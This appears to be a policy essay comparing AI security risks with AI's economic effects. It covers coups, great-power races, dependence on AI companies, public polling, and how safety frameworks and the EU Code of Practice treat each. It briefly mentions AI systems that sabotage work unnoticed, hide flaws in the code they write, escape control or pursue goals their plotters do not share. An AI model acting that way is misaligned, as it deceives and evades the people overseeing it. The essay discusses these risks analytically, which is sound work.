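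Concentrated wealth could help a plotter buy data centres, newspapers and political allies, but it is less likely to give them command of armed systems. Commanding an army's drones requires access to its computers, which a president may have without being rich and a billionaire may lack. The automation of government is therefore more dangerous here than inequality itself, although very rich AI companies would be better placed than most to hide something in the systems they supply.

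This chain of events is also easier to break than the first. Developers could build models that refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them. Armies could use systems from several suppliers and keep records that a court can inspect. An AI official that always refused illegal orders would protect the law better than a human official who obeyed them out of fear.

A coup of this kind would also increase the danger from an AI whose goals differ from the plotters' goals. Plotters who rely on AI because people would refuse to help them can't easily use people to check what the AI is doing, and they would have given it control of the army.

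### Growth that shifts power between states

Since the Greek historian Thucydides, writers on international relations have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. A country that is falling behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. The three risks are that a country racing for superintelligence is overtaken by its rival, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI because they rushed to develop it.

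Suppose two countries have equal output, but AI makes one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 2%. After ten years the slower country is 22% richer, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 32%. Suppose also that they dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of output. For the slower country, fighting now is worth 50 minus its losses from the war. Waiting is worth only about 32, because its rival could then use its greater strength to insist on a better settlement for itself. The slower country is therefore better off fighting now if its losses would be less than 18.

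The faster country could remove the reason to fight by promising to be generous later, but the slower country has no way to enforce that promise. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments, which would solve this problem. AI could also help monitor arms control agreements.

AI makes the calculation more dangerous in other respects. Nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles, so both sides may overestimate their chances. Each may also fear that a sudden advance will let the other find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

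The weakest step is from a shift in power to war. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and either would lose far more in a nuclear war than the 18 in the example. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as running data centres. They think war becomes more likely if one side can see that its rival's AI is improving itself very quickly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

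Most of their paper is about a race that governments enter out of fear, so only part of it concerns the effects of peaceful growth. They also doubt that the race has begun. They argue that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its restrictions on chip exports, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. They worry that talk of a race could start one. They want the two countries to work together on safety research, which could succeed even if the countries can't agree on limits.

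### AI companies too important to restrain

Commercial success can weaken security inside a country too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, interviewed dozens of people in AI companies, investment firms and governments about how the industry will make money. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that security experts have given this question too little attention, apart from noting that competition may lead companies to cut corners.

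Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so a company that sells mainly to them has a commercial reason to make its models reliable. Consumers tend to demand less safety, because they often can't judge how safe a product is and much of the harm from an unsafe one may fall on other people. CNAS is also concerned about companies that keep their best models for their own use, because then no customer sees how the models behave and the government may know little about them.

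The greater danger to oversight comes from a company that the country can't do without. CNAS warns that a provider that becomes "too big to fail" could erode the government's power to protect national security. Suppose that banks, hospitals and the tax office all depend on one provider, and a regulator finds a flaw that will take a week to repair, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster in that time. The expected loss is $5 billion, but suspending the service for the week would cost the economy $20 billion, so the regulator leaves it running. If customers could move to another provider within a day, the suspension would cost about $3 billion, and the regulator would order it.

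The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a government that depends on a company will fail to control it. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments that had just rescued their largest banks made them hold more capital and undergo regular stress tests. However, those rules followed a serious crisis, and the worst AI failures may leave nobody able to learn from them.

CNAS points out that a market with many small providers would make it harder to control access to powerful models or to agree on safety practices, and it does not conclude that the industry should be broken up. It recommends that companies report severe risks to the government, that the law make clear who pays for accidents, and that public agencies buy only safe systems. These measures would serve both economic and security policy by making safety profitable.

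O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and blame the pursuit of growth itself. They argue that an economy that rewards endless expansion will produce AI systems that pursue it too, even when this harms people. They would treat AI as a common resource and favour tools over autonomous agents. They identify real incentives to neglect safety, but abandoning growth wouldn't remove all of them, just as having no private shareholders didn't stop the Soviet Union from racing to build nuclear weapons.

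### Could welfare, time or growth prevent the harm?

One objection to both of the first two mechanisms is that rich countries already support people who can't work, and could extend that support. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies that could work throughout the transition from today's economy to one in which AI does all essential production, research and decision-making. It also explains that such policies would be necessary because the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since every person has one brain, while ownership of capital is concentrated and ownership of AI even more so.

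There would probably be enough money to compensate workers for lost income. Suppose workers receive 50 out of a national income of 100, and AI raises the total to 150 but reduces workers' income to 37.5. A tax of about 11% on everyone else's income would restore what the workers had lost and still leave the rest of the population with twice their previous income.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution can reduce poverty while making the loss of influence worse. People who once funded the government would depend on it for their income, which would give it more power over them as their influence over it declined. The paper on token taxes concludes that countries should tax AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The form of support may also matter. A share in a national fund that citizens own by law is harder to take away than a benefit that a minister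 can cut in the next budget, though a determined government could remove either.

Another objection is that the effects may come slowly. Slow change would greatly reduce the risk of unrest, because people could retire, retrain or choose different careers before their work disappeared. It would help much less with the first mechanism, which is gradual by definition, because citizens who lose a little influence each year may never reach a moment when resistance seems urgent. Jedlička's argument about expectations complicates the objection, since people may react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur.

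Rendall and colleagues accept that growth could also ease conflict by calming tensions between countries, encouraging more liberal governments and removing scarcity as a reason to fight. This is most convincing for disputes over things that AI can make plentiful, such as food or energy, and less so for disputes over territory or military advantage, which one country can gain only at another's expense. In the example of the two countries, the slower one had a reason to fight even though it was getting richer every year.

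### If misuse and AI takeover had been prevented

Even if every AI system did what its lawful owner asked, and no criminal or government could use one to attack or oppress people, most of the first mechanism would still operate. It does not require AI systems to disobey, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be sufficient. An AI that lawfully replaces an accountant reduces her influence over the government, however well it behaves. These assumptions would rule out automated repression, but a government could still legally close schools because it no longer needed educated workers.

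Unrest would also continue, because people can riot without AI. It would be more like the unrest of 1830, which endangered farmhouses and some of the people in them, and it could still bring a violent party to power. The assumption rules out only AI-assisted attacks and AI-assisted repression.

If all misuse of AI were prevented, an AI-enabled coup could not happen, because it is a form of misuse, but its economic causes would remain. A few owners of AI companies could still gain control of policy lawfully by paying for campaigns and buying newspapers. This is the danger Amodei has in mind when he worries about wealth and democracy.

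Power would still shift between countries that grew at different speeds, and they could fight over it with the weapons they already have. Dependence on AI companies creates a different problem, because preventing misuse and takeover is ongoing work. Companies release new models, criminals look for new weaknesses, and inspectors have to keep testing and sometimes order a company to stop. An economist who assumes that security has been solved also assumes that governments can keep giving such orders, even to companies their economies have come to depend on.

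## Why do other analysts put the economy first, or refuse to rank the two?

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously object to putting security first. Some want governments to address AI's effects on jobs before catastrophic risks. The Trump administration regards a strong AI industry as a form of security. Others think governments have to weigh security against economic aims, or look for measures that serve both.

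### Harms that are nearer or more certain

*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) includes an interview with Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school. Mollick agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that this worry draws attention away from effects already on their way. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them. He says most chief executives he meets don't know what to do with the technology and don't want pure automation.

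That last observation is a good reason to act on the economy early. A company that hasn't decided whether AI will assist its junior accountants or replace them may respond to a training grant. The same grant will achieve much less once the company has dismissed them and reorganised its offices around AI.

But a later harm can require earlier action if prevention takes longer to prepare. Suppose that job losses will begin in two years and a government needs six months to set up wage insurance. A new kind of epidemic may arrive in eight years, but the vaccine factories would take seven years to build. The government can wait 18 months before it starts on wage insurance, but only a year before it starts on the factories.

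Certainty is a better reason than nearness to put the economy first, but security risks are no longer clearly less certain than economic effects. AI systems have broken into real organisations, and an intelligence service has used one to build a surveillance platform. Researchers still disagree about whether AI has cost young people jobs. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) cites the polling company Gallup as saying that fears of losing work to AI still appear to exceed what has happened so far. Mollick's argument does count against putting human extinction first, because extinction remains speculative, but it doesn't justify neglecting hackers.

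A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar case, urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow while AI poses risks today. The title of a 2024 reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the usual answer, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though the houses will probably never burn down.

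### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms is causal, so researchers can test it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break it into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Each of these effects supposedly draws attention away from present harms.

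Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the steps. The success of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the alarm, without one having caused the other. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and power, and in tobacco and energy they used that influence to play risks down. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which suggests that catastrophic risk had not distracted him from other harms.

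Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so he has a stake in the answer. The Californian example is also out of date, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. And Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data may make it fairer but might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

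The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Everybody then rated possible effects of AI, including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

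On a five-point scale, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. They also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in June. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Only the May experiment showed any sign of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The effect disappeared when they repeated the question in June with a larger sample.

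This is good evidence about individuals who have just read five headlines, weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, and little evidence about institutions. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate two dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends six of its ten hearings on bioweapons has four left for everything else. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether warnings of catastrophe distract the people who set agendas, award research money and direct regulators. To find out, somebody would have to compare hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after a wave of warnings.

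### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Americans heard far more about extinction than the participants in those experiments did. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

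At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

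Fear for jobs has not faded either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that concern about jobs was also widespread. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by TechRadar, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In Gallup's surveys, the share of college graduates who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 29% in the latest survey. Warnings of extinction became much more prominent over the same years. Polls can't show how worried people would have been about jobs without those warnings, but this trend is hard to reconcile with a strong distraction effect.

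Warning of extinction may even be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the result. If the result still holds, campaigners for safety rules might win more support by talking about jobs.

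Experts' concerns are also spread across several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, asking them to choose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. Even the top figure is only about twice the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random.

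Even if the distraction argument were right, it would not automatically put the economy first. The Nation uses it to draw attention to war. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill. The article argues that fear of machines escaping human control keeps people from thinking about machines that follow orders. Both are security risks by the definitions used here.

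### Leadership as a form of security

The Trump administration puts the economy first for a different reason. *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan of July 2025, argued that the country with the largest AI industry and the most users will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Earlier that year, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

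On this view, commercial success leads to military strength. AI companies that earn more can buy more chips and train better models, which the armed forces then use. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, who studies China and new technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the commander of US forces in the Middle East, who said that AI had cut the time needed to identify targets in Iran from hours or days to seconds. McGuire calls the American lead "the priority on which all other national security priorities depend". A rule that slows AI companies would then cost the country security as well as income, so there would be little reason to rank the two.

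People who want more caution may also value a country's lead in AI, since it gives the country time to pause and test a dangerous model without falling behind.

The objection is that a country trying to lead may never use its lead for testing. Suppose two countries are level in a race to build a very powerful system. Winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hasty one has a 20% chance. If both take the same approach, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it wins nine times out of ten. The table shows the expected value for one country.

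| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| Hurry | 75.9 | 56.0 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each then gets a payoff of 56.0 instead of the 68.6 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of 2%. Neither country can reach the better outcome by being more careful alone.

The result depends on how bad it is to lose. If second place is worth more than about 59, a country whose rival is careful does better by being careful too, though each still has to trust the other. The administration's case is therefore most persuasive if a Chinese lead would be a disaster for the United States. But believing that it would be makes the race more dangerous, and even more so if leaders in Beijing believe the same about an American lead.

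A lead also does not stop criminals from using a model that is already public. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made this point in a June 2026 interview for the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. He estimated that Chinese developers were about eight months behind American ones. Chinese developers tend to publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models without safeguards. He expected them to soon publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. He said officials in Washington had talked to him at length about staying ahead of China but had nothing to say about criminals and terrorists.

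Mallaby also doubts that building the best model first would decide the contest. He calls the idea of a permanent lead through self-improving models the "singularity delusion", because a model in a laboratory still needs data centres, electricity, legal agreements and willing managers before it changes an economy or an army. In China he saw companies using less advanced models, for example in cameras and robots that inspect and repair the high-speed trains between Shanghai and Beijing. If he is right, national strength depends on how well the whole economy uses AI, and delaying a new model by a few months to test it does much less harm than the administration fears.

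### Mallaby's trilemma

In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Mallaby argues that the United States has three conflicting goals for AI, which he calls the AI trilemma. The goals are national security, which means staying ahead of China and preventing attacks; economic security, which means keeping innovation going; and societal security, which means protecting and reassuring an anxious public.

The word "trilemma" comes from economics, where the best-known example is strict. A country can't fix its exchange rate, let money move freely across its borders and set its own interest rates all at once, because any two of these rule out the third. Mallaby makes the looser claim that his three goals conflict "in certain respects".

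Those conflicts are easy to find. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, banks had time to repair their systems, but companies without access lacked the best tool for finding their own flaws. Stopping businesses from replacing staff with AI would reassure workers but slow the adoption that Mallaby thinks will decide the contest with China. Voters also have conflicting wishes. Most Americans in the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also wanted the United States to move faster than China.

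Mallaby uses the Cold War to illustrate a conflict within national security, between staying ahead of a rival and cooperating with it to stop dangerous technology from spreading. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other, and he points out that the only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had any. To keep the weapons from spreading, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency and later signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. He concludes that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, and that cooperation against terrorists and criminals is more urgent than a larger lead. He would relax export controls on chips a little if that persuaded China to cooperate.

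The comparison has weaknesses. Deterrence is less reliable when rivals can't measure each other's AI capability the way they once counted missiles. The treaty worked partly because enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant. Training a frontier model also takes large, visible data centres, as Mallaby stresses, but anyone can copy the model's weights at almost no cost once they are published. An AI treaty would have to prevent publication, because inspections afterwards would come too late.

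For domestic policy, Mallaby wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release and ban those that fail, much as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. He has also proposed a tax on risk, similar in principle to pollution taxes, which make a factory pay for the damage it does to its neighbours.

Suppose a new model will earn its developer $3 billion and cause an expected $1 billion of harm to other people. Safeguards costing $200 million would reduce that harm to $300 million. Without a tax, the developer gains little by buying them. With a tax equal to the expected harm, the safeguards cut its tax bill by $700 million, so it buys them and keeps $2.5 billion. The government collects $300 million, which it could spend on retraining displaced workers. The tax can therefore serve all three of Mallaby's goals, which are continued innovation, less danger and help for those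 workers.

However, to set the tax, the regulator would need to know the expected harm, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues prefer limited trials. A tax also can't deal with extinction, because no company could cover the damages and nobody would survive to collect them. Compulsory testing is better suited to the gravest dangers, while a tax might work for fraud and break-ins, where insurers can build up a record of losses.

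The trilemma may also exaggerate the conflict. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. A test that people trusted could reassure the public and make cautious hospitals and banks more willing to use AI. The economy might then gain more from wider use than it lost from the delay.

### Preparing for both at once

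If capable models will spread whatever governments do, it makes sense to look for measures that help with many kinds of harm and don't depend on controlling the models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) takes this approach in announcing a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart opinions about AI on two axes: how seriously people take its power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations, that stand between a capable model and real change. Many heads of AI companies take the technology seriously and ignore the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing model development is the main way to keep people safe. Other people understand the bottlenecks and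 want to keep them to protect existing jobs and institutions. The three researchers want more work from people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, while a sceptic answers that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. They agree with the sceptic but also want to ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by doing some testing in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

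For security, they favour a broad set of defences, not just alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. They consider the most neglected defence to be resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover. A second payment network, for example, keeps shops open whether hackers have attacked the main one or its AI supplier has gone bankrupt. Unemployment insurance that pays out quickly helps workers whether they lost their jobs to automation or because a cyberattack closed their employer. Officials can fund these measures without deciding whether security or the economy comes first.

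In the earlier formula for the value of an economy under threat, (1 − *p*)*G* + *pL*, most safety work is meant to lower *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, while resilience raises *L*, what is left afterwards. If *p* is 5%, *G* is 100 and *L* is 40, the expected value is 97. Raising *L* to 60 increases it to 98. With *L* still at 40, safety work would have to cut *p* by about 1.7 percentage points to achieve the same gain.

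This approach has a limit, because after human extinction *L* is zero and no backup system can raise it. Resilience can still make extinction less likely by stopping smaller disasters from growing, for instance when hospitals have the masks and ventilation to contain an epidemic. But it helps little against an AI system that has already defeated the people who would carry out the recovery.

Bottlenecks also slow honest users far more than attackers. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it lets AI treat patients, but a thief needs none of these to use AI against the hospital. An AI company also needs few outside permissions to use its own models for research. It is therefore more reasonable to expect gradual change in employment than in cybercrime, and a society that relies on gradual change in both could be prepared for job losses but not for attacks.

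One important disagreement is over whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but those solutions are easy to check, so they don't refute the claim. The gap could still close, and the three researchers plan to repeat their test with newer models to notice early if it does.

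Their emphasis has changed since Narayanan and Kapoor published the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. That essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the idea that it is a separate and possibly superintelligent species. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay became popular because people would like it to be true, and considers work on governance and alignment too urgent to wait. In the 2026 article, they call AI transformative and want early warning of AI that improves itself, which leaves more room for her worry. They still disagree with her about how to divide effort between the models and everything around them.

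### The backlash argument

Some analysts want governments to help displaced workers because security policy depends on elections, and voters who have lost their livelihoods may not support that policy.

McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election. He cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. At that rate, capabilities would double eight times in the roughly 32 months before the election, reaching about 250 times today's level. This kind of measure tracks the length of tasks models can complete, so a 250-fold increase doesn't mean 250 times as many lost jobs. But AI is already unpopular, with 26% of voters positive about it and 46% negative in the polls he quotes. He argues that productivity figures will not console people who lose their jobs.

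He concludes that neither near-total freedom for AI companies nor a drastic pause can last politically. He wants the government to test advanced models before release, limit its own use of AI for surveillance, share the profits of AI more widely and preserve the lead over China, all at the same time. He argues that sharing the profits helps keep the lead, because the country can't stay ahead in a technology that its voters are determined to stop.

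Glenn Hubbard, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group make a similar case in a November 2026 commentary for *Barron's* that Mint also published. They approve of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, whose chair, Jay Clayton, has to plan for threats from AI, but call it "the bare minimum". They warn that unless the government gives displaced workers as much attention, the country may never reach the AI era, and the grander concerns will be moot.

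Hubbard and Pardue use trade with China as a precedent for AI. That trade lowered prices, widened the choice of goods and created jobs in services, but it also destroyed factory jobs, especially in particular towns. The government did too little for the people there, and the resulting anger turned both parties against globalisation. Hubbard and Pardue think the opposition to new data centres may be the first sign of a similar backlash.

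They would spend more on community colleges, supplement low wages through the tax system and expand wage insurance, which replaces part of what a worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. If an office worker on $60,000 could only find work at $40,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year. The United States has offered such insurance to workers hurt by foreign trade, but strict conditions kept most people out.

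The trade example supports only part of the argument. Anger about imports led to more restrictions on trade, so anger about AI would probably lead to more restrictions on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A politician would risk little with these voters by promising compulsory testing, but much more by asking them to accept fast development and a nearby data centre to compete with China.

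Neglecting displaced workers therefore threatens the leadership strategy more than it threatens safety rules. It could still harm safety, because angry voters may choose restrictions that do little good. A ban on data centres in one state, for example, might only move the computers to another, and the models running on them would be no less dangerous. Experts who want well-designed rules have a reason to get them passed before the anger peaks.

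### What can't be left until later

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose a test that doesn't separate security from the economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, the 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to a little over two. They expect many problems to arrive close together, including AI takeover, new weapons, small groups seizing power and disputes over resources in space.

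People don't have to solve all of these now, because the same AI could later help with research, forecasting and negotiation. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to concentrate on problems that will arrive before that help does, or that people will have lost the chance to solve by then.

Replacing the old programs that run a bank is one security problem that can mostly wait. Suppose rewriting them would cost $400 million today but only $40 million in three years, when AI could do most of the work. Until then, attacks on the old programs would cost an average of $50 million a year. The bank could spend $20 million now to fix the worst flaws, which would cut those losses to $15 million a year. Fixing the worst flaws now and rewriting the programs in three years would cost $105 million, including losses from attacks, or about a quarter of the cost of rewriting them now.

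The answer changes if the bank is so central to the payment system that, even after the repairs, attacks would cost it and everyone else $150 million a year. Waiting would then cost $510 million, so the rewriting should begin at once. The test still requires numbers, including for harm to people outside the bank.

The ownership of AI companies is an economic problem that may have to be addressed early. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would put 5% of every large AI company's shares into a fund for all citizens. Today nobody knows which companies will dominate, so each can hope that its rivals will contribute most of the value. In ten years the winners will know what the law would cost them, and they may have enough money and influence to block it. AI might design a better law by then, but the legislature might not have the votes to pass it.

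Here an economic problem comes before a security problem, but in other cases the security problem comes first. An army that is about to buy automated weapons has to make sure now that the weapons will not carry out illegal orders, because after a coup it will be too late. The detailed syllabus for a retraining course, which AI may well write, can wait until it is clear which jobs are left.

The test orders problems by deadline, not importance, so a government still has to set aside problems that are urgent but trivial. It also depends on a forecast of when useful AI help will arrive. If the help comes ten years later than expected, a government that postponed half its problems will have let them grow in the meantime. The companies that own the best systems also may not share the help.

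Postponing anything on these grounds requires AI that people can trust with the work. If a model might hide a flaw in the bank's new programs, the bank can't safely leave the rewriting to it. So people need to make AI systems reliable early, at least the ones that will do the postponed work, and they may need a law on the ownership of AI companies just as early.

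## How do governments and AI companies divide the two in practice?

Most governments and AI companies assign security risks and economic effects to different teams with different powers. Security teams can often delay the release of a new model, while economic teams collect data, fund research and propose policies, usually once the model is in use.

### A shared list of risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to treating security risks and economic effects together. Governments began this series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable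 systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from widespread use of AI, cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers less than the previous edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It now covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues still include the labour market, so they evidently regard job losses as a risk that may grow as models improve.

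Their evidence on jobs is mixed. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could perform or assist with, but studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. All of this research appeared before December 2025, so it predates Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll figures, which run to June 2026.

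Bengio and colleagues point out that job losses, unlike most security risks, often come from the same use of AI that raises productivity. A developer can stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas and keep nearly everything else the model does, but it can't offer cheap automated bookkeeping without affecting bookkeepers.

A report can list jobs among the risks of AI without giving them the same weight as other risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from November, groups employment with education and social attitudes as a structural risk, and rates the current harm as limited but likely to accumulate. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so governments can accept their whole list of risks and act on only part of it.

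### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more practical force. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to affect about five to 15 companies. Before selling such a model in the EU, a company has to identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

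The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for the results of widespread AI use, including job losses. Someone who hears that the EU regulates systemic risks could therefore wrongly conclude that it regulates AI's effect on jobs.

Every company that signs the Code must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job loss is not on this list, but companies must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and risks to economic security, privacy, the environment and animal welfare.

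Mass unemployment could qualify as a threat to economic security. To count as systemic, a risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A sudden loss of office jobs to a new model might meet all three conditions. A slow decline in hiring that many older, cheaper models had contributed to would probably fail the first. The company selling the model makes the initial judgement, and it has a commercial reason to interpret the conditions narrowly.

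### What can delay a release

The leading AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, partly before the law required them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* deals with catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Two of its four thresholds concern AI that could help people make known or new chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns AI that could sabotage important work unnoticed, and the last concerns AI that automates research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

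Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically delay a model. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In one, it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is under control. In the other, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It doesn't promise more because it believes that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

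OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Unemployment might cause enough harm to meet that definition, but OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability seem to exclude it. If a model put two million people out of work, and each lost $50,000 a year for two years before finding a comparable job, they would lose $200 billion in pay, although some of that money would go to other people as profits or lower prices. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Unemployment usually builds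 up over months, and governments can respond with benefits and retraining. OpenAI doesn't mention jobs when it explains the criteria, so their exclusion is an inference. Concentrated economic power might be harder to remedy, but it would be difficult to measure, and OpenAI requires measurability too.

The tracked categories can determine whether a company may continue developing a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the framework, OpenAI has to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

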